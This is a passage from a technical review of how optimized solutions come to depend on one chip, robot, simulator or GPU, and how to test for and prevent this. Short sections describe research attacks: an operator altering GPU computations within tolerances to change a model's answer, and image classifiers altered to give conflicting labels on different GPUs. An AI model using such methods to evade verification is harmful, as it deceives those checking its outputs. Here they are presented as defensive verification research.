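Legged robots provide a more favourable example. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, matched a simulator to real robots by adjusting each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus one delay for the whole robot. About 20 seconds of leg movements supplied enough data. Policies trained in this simulator walked on the real robots, even though training did not randomly vary the robot's physical properties. Bjelonic et al. report that one set of values can serve different units of the four-legged ANYmal, although wear and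 firmware may cause small differences. They give no results for individual units, so this is weaker evidence than a test on several named robots.

### Feedback, goals and precision

Unlike a replayed recording, a policy that receives new images can respond to errors, as Bronars and colleagues point out, so the controller's gain need not determine how the robot finally behaves. For example, if an arm covers only half of each commanded distance but takes a new picture after every move, a remaining distance of 200 mm shrinks to 100, 50, 25 and then 12.5 mm.

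How often a policy uses new images therefore matters. Many policies plan a series of movements from one set of images and carry out all or part of the series before using new ones. Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated Franka Panda arm by changing the strength or direction of the arm's response and counting successes in 120 attempts. They used two policies: a version of π0.5, which outputs movements relative to the hand's current position, and X-VLA, which outputs the positions the hand should reach.

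| Change to the arm | π0.5, 50 movements per look | π0.5, 10 movements per look | X-VLA, target positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 114 | 116 |
| Half the controller gain | 23 | 109 | 117 |
| Movements rotated by 15° | 25 | 83 | 114 |
| Movements rotated by 30° | 3 | 29 | 109 |

Observing more often almost eliminated the loss from a weaker response but not the loss from a wrong direction. A rotated movement probably takes the gripper along a path that wasn't in the demonstrations, so the policy hasn't learned how to recover. Feedback may also be less effective on real hardware. When Lee and colleagues changed the gain on a real arm, the policy failed even though it received camera images.

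X-VLA lost almost nothing because it outputs target positions. If the arm falls short of one target, the next still refers to the same point in space, so the errors don't add up. This works only if the robot's estimate of its hand position is correct. In the simulation, the rotation apparently left the coordinates of the targets correct. A real arm mounted 15° off, with software that didn't account for this, would miss a point half a metre away by about 13 cm. The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues' policy, which outputs target angles for the joints. An offset in a joint sensor shifts every target, so the robot reaches the wrong place.

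A policy can fail when a camera moves, whatever type of output it produces. When Hwang and colleagues rotated the external camera by 10°, X-VLA's successes fell from 116 to 10. The same rotation of the wrist camera hardly affected X-VLA but reduced π0.5's successes from 108 to 63. An engineer who disturbs a camera while replacing an arm could easily attribute a failure to the wrong change.

How much precision a task requires probably explains much of the remaining variation. In the AgiBot tests, all the policies used the same kind of output, but training on one robot carried over to others only in the tasks with flowers and shirts, not in those with plugs and screws. Walking also tolerates error. The ANYmal that Bjelonic and colleagues commanded to walk at 1 metre per second walked at about 0.85, which is adequate, whereas a hand that moved 15% less than intended would often fail to insert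 a plug. A policy can still succeed at a precise task on several units. *USER* (2026) reports 100% success at inserting a peg on four Franka arms at two sites, but all four took part in the training.

### Robots of different models

A different robot model also has a different shape, and often a different gripper and controller. In *Polybot*, Yang, Sadigh and Finn (2023) found that the same commanded movement led to different hand positions on WidowX, Franka and Sawyer arms, so they gave their shared policy a separate output stage for each. *CRAFT* (2025) describes a smaller adjustment. One policy controlled both the Go1 and Go2, two generations of a four-legged Unitree robot, after its developers rescaled its speed commands for each.

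Robots of different models usually differ more than units of the same model. When Lee and colleagues replayed commands from a UR5 arm on a Franka, the average error was 116 to 170 mm, depending on the task, compared with 33 mm between their two Frankas.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues replaced the Panda arm with a UR5e and kept the gripper. The four policies that used a wrist camera lost at most 19% of their successes, far less than the command policy lost between two real Frankas. But the simulated arms had none of the wear or cable tension of real ones, so success on a simulated arm of another model is poor evidence that a policy will work on a second real arm of the same model.

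## How can dependence on one instance be found before deployment?

A solution that depends on one instance usually looks fine there. To find the dependence, a tester has to run the solution on other instances, or change something on the original instance that ought not to matter. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Name the population of instances that the solution must serve.
2. Hold some of them out before optimization starts.
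3. Test the finished solution on the held-out instances, and measure it again on the original one.
4. Stress the original instance by changing conditions or parts that should make no difference.
5. Trace any failure to its cause before trying to fix it.

The kind of test that is possible depends on how many instances the solution must work on. If it must work on thousands of robots or analog chips, the tester can try only a sample, so the result is a statistical estimate. The tester can try every instance if there are only three GPU types or two simulator releases to cover. One working GPU of each type is normally enough, because digital results differ between types but not between chips of the same type.

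Held-out units no longer give an unbiased test once their results are used to choose between versions of a solution. If a team tries twenty versions of a policy on the same five held-out robots and keeps the best, it has optimized for those five as well, and the chosen version's score will be too high as an estimate of how it performs on other robots.

A winning score can be partly luck, as with the evolved iCE40 oscillator, so it helps to measure the solution again on the original instance. Only the drop from that second measurement is due to the new instance. It also helps to run a reference solution, one already known to work, on every instance. If the reference fails too, the new instance or the test itself is probably at fault.

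### How many units to test

The sample size is the number of units, however many times the tester runs each one. Suppose a share p of all units would fail. The chance that n units picked at random all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Units tested, all passing | Share of all units that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
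| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If one of ten tested units fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39%, compared with 26% if none fail. With one failure, it takes 93 units to get the bound below 5%.

A tester who records a score for each unit, instead of just a pass or fail, can test fewer units. Suppose five units average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If scores are normally distributed across units, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of all units score above 0.90 − 4.2 × 0.02, or about 0.82. Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable for a solution tuned to many small component errors, but it could be badly wrong for one that exploits a quirk, because most units might then score 0.90 and a few might score zero.

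### Many trials on two robots

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the best policy for packing a phone, trained on 96 AgiBot robots, succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each of the two held-out robots. The study pools these 120 trials to get a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99.5%. That interval is sound for those two robots, but if a robot passes by succeeding in nearly every trial, the table shows that as many as 78% of all such robots could still fail.

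Pooling treats all 120 trials as independent, although trials on the same robot share its friction and calibration. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much this matters. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between units. If ρ is 0, all the robots are equally good and every trial counts in full. If ρ is 1, each robot either always succeeds or always fails, so a second trial on the same robot adds nothing. With N trials in total and m on each unit, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is

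N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For two robots with 60 trials each and a ρ of 0.2, this is 120 / (1 + 59 × 0.2), or about 9. If the average success rate is 80%, a ρ of 0.2 means that individual robots' success rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The standard error of the measured average is then 13 points, whereas 120 independent trials would give 3.7. Extra trials on the same two robots hardly help, since their value can never exceed that of 10 independent ones. Spreading the trials over more robots helps a lot:

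| Robots | Trials on each | Equivalent independent trials if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 | 43 |
| 40 | 3 | 86 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 |

The real ρ could be much lower or much higher than 0.2. Among the 54 combinations of policy and task in the fleet study's main results, the largest gap between the two robots was for a phone-charging policy that succeeded 43 times on one and 28 times on the other. The pooled interval for that policy, 50% to 68%, contains neither robot's own success rate. Over all 54 combinations, however, the squared gap between the robots averaged only about 1.4 times what chance alone would produce. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01, which would make 120 trials as informative as about 85 independent ones. But two robots can easily be alike by luck, and the ring-assembly policy that succeeded in 70% of attempts at one new workstation and 10% at another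 points to a ρ well above 0.2. Since nobody knows ρ in advance, running a few trials on each of many units is safer.

These calculations are valid only if the tester draws units at random from the population. Robots that happen to be free that week, or chips from one production batch, may be more alike than randomly drawn units. Drawing serial numbers at random from a complete list avoids this problem, though the tester may have to ship robots.

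### Tests that need only the original specimen

Often the tester has only one chip. Several tests can still reveal a dependence on it, all of which researchers have used on evolved circuits:

| Test | What a failure suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move the circuit to another region of the chip | Tuning to particular cells | Properties that the whole chip shares |
| Vary the temperature and supply voltage | Reliance on exact delays or currents | Differences between neighbouring cells |
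| Disable parts that have no wired path to the output | Reliance on an unintended physical effect | Fine tuning of the parts that are wired in |
| Rebuild the circuit in simulation | Reliance on something the simulator leaves out | Whether other chips of the type have it too |

Thompson's tone discriminator showed some dependence in all four tests, and it did perform worse on a second chip. The heating and cooling tests alone would have been a useful warning that the iCE40 oscillator might fail on other chips.

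A temperature sweep is more informative if the tester knows how large a difference between chips it imitates. The tester could measure this with the hand-made oscillator whose frequency differed by almost 6% between iCE40 chips. They could heat and cool the chip, or adjust its voltage within the manufacturer's limits, until the oscillator has sped up and slowed down by at least 6%. A circuit that keeps working over this range should tolerate a chip that is faster or slower overall. However, the sweep changes all the cells in roughly the same way, while process variation also makes some cells faster than their neighbours.

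Simulation can wrongly suggest that a circuit depends on one chip. Many of Trefzer's logic gates failed in simulation but worked on every chip tested.

None of these tests detects dependence on the surroundings unless the tester also changes the power supply, the measuring instruments and the room. Layzell's circuits that worked only with an oscilloscope attached could have passed every test in the table if it stayed connected.

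### A second physics engine

For a policy trained in simulation, another physics engine can serve as the held-out instance. The two engines should share as little code as possible, because any error in shared code would be present in both.

Failures found in one simulator, like successes, often do not occur in another. A search for failures is also an optimizer, so it exploits the quirks of the simulator it runs on. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which software that steers a car would leave its lane. When the search used one simulator, 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the others. This rose to 70% when the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads on which their results agreed.

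Sorokin and colleagues treat a failure that appears in only some simulators as invalid. This is a sensible way to save developers' time, but it can discard a real fault if only one simulator models the relevant effect. They also note that the same test can give different results when repeated in the same simulator. A tester should therefore repeat a failed test in the same simulator before attributing the failure to a difference between simulators.

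Comparing engines shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SimuGuard, a tool that traces such failures in robot benchmarks. It records every physics step and flags any object that suddenly moves faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. It then rebuilds the scene and replays the recorded motor commands from the beginning. Because the replay matches the original bit for bit, a tester can change one setting and attribute any difference in the outcome to that setting.

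In one episode, a robot put a can in a basket and let go. Within a single step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy. The benchmark's scripted demonstration, which serves as a reference solution, failed 22 times on this task, and 16 of those failures involved the same kind of ejection.

Zhou and colleagues traced the cause to version 5.3.1 of the PhysX engine. Its collision code treated very small triangles in the basket's thin wall as having no area, so it reported an overlap of about 2 cm between surfaces that were typically 1.5 cm apart, and pushed the can out to remove the overlap. Version 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold for treating triangles this way. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. The fault made this policy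 look worse than it was, but it would have made a policy look better in a task that rewarded throwing.

A test without a robot confirmed that the physics engine mattered. The team placed the can at 300 positions inside the basket. In PhysX, the can was thrown out from 91% of these positions, compared with 5% in MuJoCo. Making MuJoCo's contacts stiffer raised its rate to 42%, so the contact settings mattered too.

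This case also shows why engineers should find the cause before choosing a fix. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates objects is a standard fix for such ejections, but in new runs with this limit, the same policy's success rate on another basket task fell from 87.5% to 50%.

### The same inputs on several GPU configurations

The direct way to test a model on GPUs is to run the same inputs on several configurations and compare the results. The tester first runs everything twice on one configuration. Any difference between those two runs comes from the test itself, such as the changing date that Cooper and colleagues found in the prompts. The tester then changes the batch size, number of GPUs, software and GPU type one at a time.

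A convenient measure for text is the *divergence index*, the position of the first token at which two answers differ. *The Silent Hyperparameter* divides this index by the length of the longer answer, so answers of 400 and 500 tokens that first differ at token 100 score 0.2, and identical answers score 1. Token probabilities aren't comparable after the answers diverge, so Yuan and colleagues compared them only up to that point.

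Testers need to check settings as carefully as arithmetic. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared several programs for running language models with a reference program, in 33 comparisons each. One program, a wrapper around the reference, differed from it in none of the comparisons when both generated text with the same deterministic settings, but in 19 when each used its own defaults. For vLLM, the number of comparisons with differences rose from 10 to 22. A tester who kept the defaults would have blamed the hardware or the kernels for many differences that came from a settings file.

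*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the work of companies that run AI models, points out that testing for exact equality works only when the model, software and device are all fixed. Across GPU types, the tester has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### Comparing the margin with the deviation

The gap between a model's two highest scores determines which outputs could change on another GPU. Suppose that moving to that GPU changes each score by at most e. The top score can fall by e while the second-highest rises by e, so the output can change only if the gap is 2e or less. If e is 0.03, every output with a gap above 0.06 will stay the same on that GPU.

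The rule saves a lot of computation because only outputs with small leads need checking on the second GPU. A tester can estimate e by running a modest sample of inputs on both GPUs, then run the full set on one GPU to find those outputs. Cooper and colleagues found that texts diverged where the rule predicts. At the first differing token, the median lead was 0.125 in bfloat16 and less than 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the deviations are also far smaller.

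Choosing e is difficult because a few deviations are much larger than the rest. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used the rule in *MarginGate* to make answers independent of batch size. The system recalculates a token with a slower, repeatable method whenever the token's lead is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they tried several values on a set of mathematics problems and kept the smallest that made every answer identical to the reference.

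For Llama-3.1-8B, batch size changed about 0.5% of the tokens on those problems, but the system had to recalculate almost 19% of all tokens to catch every change. For a reasoning model, it had to recalculate half. For about 10% of the reasoning model's changed tokens, one of the two competing tokens was not among the top 50 in the other run. Rounding differences of ordinary size cannot explain this, and a threshold based on typical deviations would have missed these cases. A threshold that works on one set of problems may also fail on another, although Chu and colleagues tested theirs on three further datasets.

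### Finding the layer where results part

When a model gives different results on two GPUs, a tester can save the output of every layer on both and look for the first difference. Cooper and colleagues did this after replacing most of a model's calculations with versions that give the same bits on every GPU. One answer to a school mathematics problem still differed on the H100. The model's initial calculations matched exactly. The results then differed by about 0.00000006 in the first attention layer, where the attention calculation was among those they had not replaced.

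The first difference isn't always the one that changes the answer. To find out which layers matter, Möller and colleagues copied results between devices. They ran an image through the first i layers on one GPU, copied the output to a second GPU and completed the calculation there. Let a be the label that the first GPU gives on its own and b the label that the second gives. For each i, they calculated

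δ(i) = score of a − score of b.

δ is negative when the second GPU runs every layer (i = 0) and positive when the first GPU does. In a model with four layers, δ values of −4, 3, 3, 4 and 4 millionths for i = 0 to 4 would mean that the first layer causes nearly all of the disagreement. Values of −4, −2, 1, −1 and 3 millionths would mean that it builds up over several layers.

Möller and colleagues applied this to models that they had altered to give conflicting labels, and found both patterns. In one example with a Vision Transformer, the first layer, which divides the image into patches, caused most of the change. In ResNet and EfficientNet, the differences accumulated from layer to layer like a random walk, so there is no single layer to repair. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a customer who can only send prompts cannot use it.

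### How large a difference to accept

Finding the layer doesn't show whether the difference is ordinary rounding or a mistake. Theory gives a limit for each operation. For n numbers added one after another, the rounding error is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (sum of the numbers' absolute values),

where u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers of size 1, the limit is about 1. This is correct but too generous to be much use, because it assumes that every rounding error goes in the same direction. A version that treats the errors as random gives about 0.06, with over 99.9% confidence.

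Tolerances based on measurements are even tighter. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran 50 inputs through each of several models on four types of Nvidia GPU. They measured how much each operation's results differed between each pair of GPUs and set the tolerances at three times the largest differences. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. These tolerances raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

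They also simulated a dishonest operator who alters the results of many operations to change the model's answer, while keeping each alteration within the accepted limit. This never worked with measured tolerances, but with the worst-case limits it worked in up to 59% of attempts on one model. A tolerance that is too loose could also hide a genuine fault.

When two results differ by too much, *TAO* divides the model into parts, finds the first part where the difference in outputs exceeds the tolerance for that part, and divides it again. If each round halves the number of operations, ten rounds can find one operation among 1,000. The published tolerances apply to 32-bit arithmetic and four GPU types, so another GPU type or number format would need its own measurements.

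*Differential testing* looks for faults by running two implementations on the same inputs and comparing their outputs, so nobody has to know the correct answer in advance. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) describes a tool that does this for mathematical functions. It writes a small GPU program and a matching one for an ordinary processor, runs both, and keeps changing the inputs to find values for which the results differ.

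Random inputs can expose behaviour that nobody thought to test for. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) compares software models of Nvidia's matrix units with real GPUs on random numbers, and uses each mismatch to improve the model. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) does the same for AMD and calculates an upper bound on the chance of a mismatch. If about 3 million random inputs produce no mismatch, the formula for passing units gives 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a million would. Here n is the number of inputs, not chips, so the result does not cover defective chips. With an accurate model, a tester could predict how a GPU type rounds without having one.

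### What can still get through

Any test that runs a fixed set of examples can miss failures that only rare inputs trigger. If one input in 10,000 triggers a failure, a test with 1,000 random inputs has only a 10% chance of including such an input. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 inputs. Testing on more chips or robots helps little if each runs the same inputs.

Joints wear, cables stretch and phase-change memory drifts with age, so a unit that passes today may fail next year. Including old units in the sample gives some idea of the effect of ageing. For units in service, the owner can replay a short recorded movement or a fixed set of inputs at regular intervals and compare the results with those from the first day.

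Tests on existing GPU types and simulator releases don't cover future ones. The bound for n passing units doesn't apply to them either, because a new type or release is not a random draw from the old ones. In practice, developers can keep the tests and rerun them whenever a new type or release arrives.

Deliberately planted dependence is the hardest to find, because the attacker chooses an input that the tester is unlikely to try. The altered image classifiers of Möller and colleagues would pass a comparison of two GPU types on thousands of ordinary pictures. The margin rule still applies to the attacker's picture, so a system that checks the top label's lead on every picture it receives could flag it. The threshold would need to be higher than ordinary GPU differences require, because the attack also enlarges those differences. On the Vision Transformer, creating a near tie alone succeeded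 in 56% of attempts, and enlarging the differences as well raised this to 96%.

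## Does optimizing on many instances prevent it?

Optimizing on several instances usually reduces dependence on any one of them, but only for the kinds of variation those instances contain. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a policy for plugging in a phone charger succeeded in 1% of attempts on new robots after learning from an operator's corrections on one robot. A policy that learned from corrections on many robots succeeded in 60%.

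### Average or worst case

An ordinary search looks for the solution s with the highest J(s, h₀), its score on one instance. The alternative is to score candidates on n instances and maximize one of these:

average: (1/n) · Σ J(s, hᵢ)

worst case: the lowest of J(s, h₁), …, J(s, hₙ).

Scoring solutions by their average or by their worst case can change which one wins. Suppose circuit A scores 1.00 on four chips and 0.40 on a fifth, while circuit B scores 0.85 on all five. A has the higher average, 0.88, but B has the better worst case. A manufacturer that can test each chip and discard the bad ones would prefer A, while one that can't would probably prefer B.

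A worst-case score depends on a single instance, so one damaged chip in the sample can misdirect the search. The score also becomes stricter as the sample grows. If a design's scores are normally distributed across chips, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below. A compromise is to average the worst few scores, such as the worst five out of 50.

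The worst score in a sample doesn't guarantee a minimum for other units either. If a design was made without reference to any of six randomly picked chips, each chip is equally likely to be the worst, so the sixth has a one in six chance of scoring below the other five. The chance is higher if a search chose the design because it did well on the first five.

Gordon and Bentley describe an experiment in which Thompson evolved a robot controller that stored its rules in a small memory, where any bit could stick at 0 or 1. Once good controllers had evolved, Thompson tested them with the single fault that did the most damage. Some of these controllers already tolerated most faults. As the search concentrated on the worst fault, its controllers at first tolerated fewer faults than before, but it later found some that tolerated any single fault.

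### Fixed instances or fresh ones

A search can use the same instances in every round or change them between rounds. In the earlier example of a ten-round search on one chip, the winner gained 15.9 points that carried over to other chips and 15.9 that did not. Using the same five chips in every round changes these figures to 20.5 and 4.1, but takes five times as many measurements. Using a different single chip in each round gives 15.9 and 1.6, because an advantage specific to an earlier chip no longer counts on the current one. Changing chips therefore removes most of the gain that doesn't carry over, without extra measurements. In a real search, where general improvements eventually run out, it should also stop later rounds from adding gains that work on only one chip.

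Evolving a circuit further under a single new condition can make it worse under the original ones, so a search has to keep testing circuits under every condition that matters. Adrian Stoica's group took circuits that had failed or degraded at extreme temperatures and evolved them further at those temperatures, which restored their function. But according to Gordon and Bentley, after 200 generations, circuits that had worked perfectly under standard conditions often performed worse under those conditions.

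Fresh samples also help only if each one provides information about the rest. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve circuits that multiply two small numbers, using part of the multiplication table as the test. This never produced a circuit that could multiply in general, even when they tested each generation on a new random part of the table. Square-root circuits sometimes did acceptably well on untested inputs, when the missing cases affected only the least important digits.

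Imamura, Foster and Krings suggested that multiplication is hard to learn from a sample because every entry in the table carries equally important information. Chips are a more favourable case because two chips of the same design have nearly everything in common. But a rare defect is like an entry missing from the sample, and a search that tests circuits only on normal chips doesn't select for circuits that tolerate it.

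### Thompson's five chips

After finding that the tone discriminator lost performance when moved, Thompson tried to evolve a more robust one. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) is the main paper on this work. Thompson identified seven factors that affected the circuit:

- temperature
- supply voltage
- differences in fabrication
- the chip's packaging
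- the surrounding electronics
- the load on the output
- the circuit's position on the chip.

The circuit's *operational envelope* was the range over which it should tolerate these factors. Thompson took the final population from the original experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of the envelope.

Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases. They give no accuracy figures, and they don't explain what happened in the fifth case or mention a test on a sixth chip. If the five cases are the five chips, then the search used all of them, and the result shows how well the circuit did on the chips it was optimized on. This is encouraging, because one design apparently coped with several quite different chips, but it doesn't measure the instance gap.

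Five chips can also cover only a small part of the possible combinations of conditions. Seven factors with just two settings each would give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Choosing extreme settings is sensible if a circuit that works when hot and when cold also works in between, and if the factors act more or less independently. But a circuit might tolerate heat and low voltage separately and fail when they occur together. When several conditions differ between two chips, a failure on one doesn't show which condition caused it.

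*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) reports a later experiment. As Gordon and Bentley describe it, the task was similar to the original one and the tests again covered a range of conditions, but the circuit also received a 6 MHz clock signal that it could use or ignore. The circuit used the clock, which makes the timing problem much easier because a 6 MHz signal ticks 3,000 times while a 1 kHz tone is high and 300 times while a 10 kHz tone is high.

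Thompson and Layzell then ran the design in a digital circuit simulator, and it behaved exactly like the real circuit. The original tone discriminator had never worked in simulation. A digital simulator does not model one chip's stray capacitances, so the match is strong evidence that the new circuit did not need them. The search found a circuit that worked within the rules of digital design, even though nobody had imposed those rules. The circuit was still unusual, with many brief signals of a kind that conventional designers try to keep from affecting the result.

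The two changes make it hard to say why this circuit was portable. The varied conditions penalized any reliance on one chip's delays, and the clock offered a better way to keep time. Gordon and Bentley mention no run with a clock and only one chip, which would have separated their effects. Both changes were plausibly necessary, since a search can replace an unreliable mechanism only if a reliable one is available.

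### A simulator as one of the instances

Stoica's mixtrinsic evolution applies the same principle to two very different instances, scoring some candidates in simulation and others on hardware. If half the candidates go to each, a design that works only in simulation has an even chance of a good score in any generation and about a 3% chance of five good scores in a row. The method needs no more measurements than an ordinary search, whereas testing every candidate in both places would double the number.

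Gordon and Bentley add that Stoica's group later used several software models with different manufacturing processes, tests and time resolutions. The group also proposed the opposite approach of rewarding circuits that behave differently in simulation and on hardware, to discover effects that the simulator leaves out.

The approach also helped with custom chips. Their circuits are permanent, so a search cannot test candidates on them without manufacturing each one. When Stoica's group evolved logic gates for such a chip, they simulated every candidate at several frequencies and with several loads, but divided the tests with different process models, voltages and temperatures among the candidates. At the end, they ran all the tests on each final circuit.

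Some of the final circuits failed some of these tests, which is unsurprising because the search had not tested any candidate over the whole range. Every circuit that the group put through the full validation then worked in silicon. Dividing the tests among candidates saves time, but the final circuit still needs to be run through all of them.

### Randomizing the simulated robot

*Domain randomization* applies the multi-instance objective to simulators. Before each simulated trial, the software draws the robot's properties ξ at random from a distribution p, and training maximizes

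average of J(policy, ξ) over ξ drawn from p.

The software can vary physical properties such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay, as well as camera position, lighting and sensor noise. Noise-aware training of analog networks also varies the chip's errors.

The main decision is how wide to make the ranges. Take an arm that covers only a fraction c of each distance it receives as a command, and a policy that cannot tell which arm it is controlling. To move the hand 10 mm with the smallest average squared error, it should command

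10 × (average of c) / (average of c²) mm.

The table shows the result for three ranges of c, with every value in a range equally likely:

| Simulated arms cover | Command | Movement of an 80% arm | Movement of a 60% arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5 mm | 10.0 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 50% to 90% | 13.9 mm | 11.1 mm | 8.3 mm |
| 20% to 120% | 12.2 mm | 9.8 mm | 7.3 mm |

The moderate range improves accuracy on the 60% arm but makes the 80% arm overshoot, so the policy is more robust but performs somewhat worse on the designer's original arm. For the 60% arm, the widest range is worse than no randomization. That range includes very responsive arms that would overshoot badly on a large command, so the policy learns to give smaller commands to all arms.

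A policy with memory can avoid much of this compromise. If it commands 13.9 mm and the hand moves 8.3 mm, it can estimate that this arm moves 60% of the commanded distance and command 16.7 mm next time. Randomization then trains the policy to identify the robot and adjust to it, but only if the policy can observe the difference and has time to react.

In 2018, OpenAI gave an early demonstration with a robot hand that turned a block to show a requested face. A policy with memory, trained entirely in simulation, achieved a median of 13 successful turns in a row on the real hand when trained with randomization and zero when trained without it. Randomization required more computing, since reaching the same performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of about three.

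Designers can set the ranges by measuring several real units and adding a margin. OpenAI later automated this choice for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, starting with narrow ranges and widening each one when the policy performed well at its edge. This procedure measures how much variation the policy can handle, which may be more or less than the variation among real robots.

Recent results are mixed on how much randomization a robot needs. Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal policies without randomizing physical properties, and the policies walked on real robots because the team had first matched the simulator to real measurements. Randomizing properties within one simulator leaves its collision code and numerical methods unchanged, so a policy can still exploit their errors. Lei and colleagues dealt with this by training one policy in several simulators at once. Its success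 rate in MuJoCo was more than 50 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained only in Isaac Sim.

### From a few real robots to 96

Real robots vary without anyone having to model the variation, but each one costs money. Müller and Koltun (2020), in *OpenBot*, reduced the cost by building small wheeled robots that use a smartphone as camera and computer. A body costs $50, or about $30 each if someone builds five. They trained a driving policy on three bodies and tested it on a fourth, and they report that the approach is robust across bodies and across phones priced from $120 to $750. Testing on one new body shows that such transfer is possible but gives little idea of how often it would fail.

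The AgiBot study is much larger. Its policies first learned from demonstrations, then from operators who took over when a robot went wrong, and finally from the robots' own attempts. The table gives success rates on two robots that supplied no training data:

| Task | Corrections on one robot | Corrections on many robots | After learning from own attempts | Robots in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
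| Putting flowers in a vase | 86% | 98% | 99% | 16 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 77% | 86% | 98% | 16 |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 1% | 60% | 98% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool with screws | 2% | 82% | 93% | 32 |
| Packing a phone in its box | 2% | 79% | 98% | 96 |

The difference between the first two columns is largest for the tasks that need the most precision, where training on one robot had seriously hurt performance. The policies trained on more robots also learned from more data, operators and workstations, so the number of robots is only part of the explanation.

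In the final stage, operators only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searched for similar moments in successful attempts, including those of other robots. Training then concentrated on what the robots had done around those moments. This lets a robot that repeatedly fumbles a charger learn from another that handles it well.

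Success generally rose with the size of the fleet. The success rate for packing a phone was 79% before this stage, 87% after training with 16 robots and 98% with 96 robots. With eight robots, the policies for packing a phone and assembling a stool got worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that eight robots may have produced too few kinds of successful attempt to cover the failures.

Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots collected about six times as much data as 16. The comparison can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data. Running 16 robots for six times as long would separate them. If training on that data also gave 98% on new robots, the variety of hardware would matter less than the result suggests.

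How the software used the training data mattered at least as much as the number of robots. With 16 robots, success at packing a phone fell from 87% to 64% when the software sampled successful attempts evenly and ignored the failures. This drop of 22.5 percentage points is about twice the gain from expanding the fleet to 96 robots.

Adding robots did not always help when people supplied the corrections. As the fleet grew, success levelled off for the charger and the phone box and declined for the stool. One possible reason is that operators could not watch so many robots closely enough to correct them well. A large fleet also needs constant attention to faults. During a run of almost seven hours with 96 robots, some part of the system failed every 22 minutes on average. Software designed for the purpose kept the other robots running, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

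### Performance given up, and variation left out

A solution that works on all units often has to give up performance that most of them could provide. Suppose a circuit's delay averages 10 nanoseconds across chips, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nanoseconds. A clock period of about 11.5 nanoseconds is long enough for 99.9% of the chips, but it makes the average chip run 13% slower than it could. According to *Variability-Aware Circuit Performance Optimisation Through Digital Reconfiguration* (Campos, 2015), traditional device models tend to be too conservative because they include large margins for such variation. The more the units differ, the more performance is lost, as in the banknote simulations.

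A developer can often optimize on every GPU type and simulator build that matters, so the main remaining risk is a new GPU type or simulator release.

Optimizing on many instances can still fail on physical units if the instances vary too little or omit a kind of variation. Xu and colleagues' noise-aware network did poorly because the noise in its training was far smaller than the chips' errors. Omitting a factor can be just as harmful. If a designer randomizes friction and motor strength but assumes perfect joint sensors, the policy may never learn to check the gripper's position with the camera. A small sensor offset can then make it miss a socket, however many simulated robots it trained on.

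## When is it better to standardize the platform or calibrate each unit?

A solution that works on every instance often gives up performance on most of them. Developers can instead make the instances behave alike or adjust the solution to each one. Developers of language models mostly standardize, which can slow a model considerably. Robot engineers often calibrate, which can take less than a minute but has to be repeated for every robot.

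### A clock in place of matched parts

Clocked digital design makes circuits behave alike by using a quartz crystal to set their timing, instead of parts that vary more. Ordinary crystals agree in frequency to within about 0.01%, while the unclocked oscillator that Whitley and colleagues loaded onto four iCE40 chips differed by almost 6%.

With a clock, a circuit could easily tell Thompson's two tones apart on every healthy chip. It would only need a counter to check whether the input stays high for more than 512 ticks of a 6 MHz clock. The drawbacks are that every chip has to run at a speed the slow ones can reach, and that the circuit can't use anything that happens between ticks.

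### Fixing the order of addition

Chips of one GPU type already agree, but a language model's answers can still change with the batch size, because the kernels add numbers in a different order. *Batch-invariant* kernels always use the same order. Thinking Machines had to change the three operations in a language model that add up many numbers:

- **Normalization** rescales each token's values, which requires a sum of their squares. One core computes the whole sum for each token. With four tokens and 108 cores, 104 cores have nothing to do, but the operation is short.
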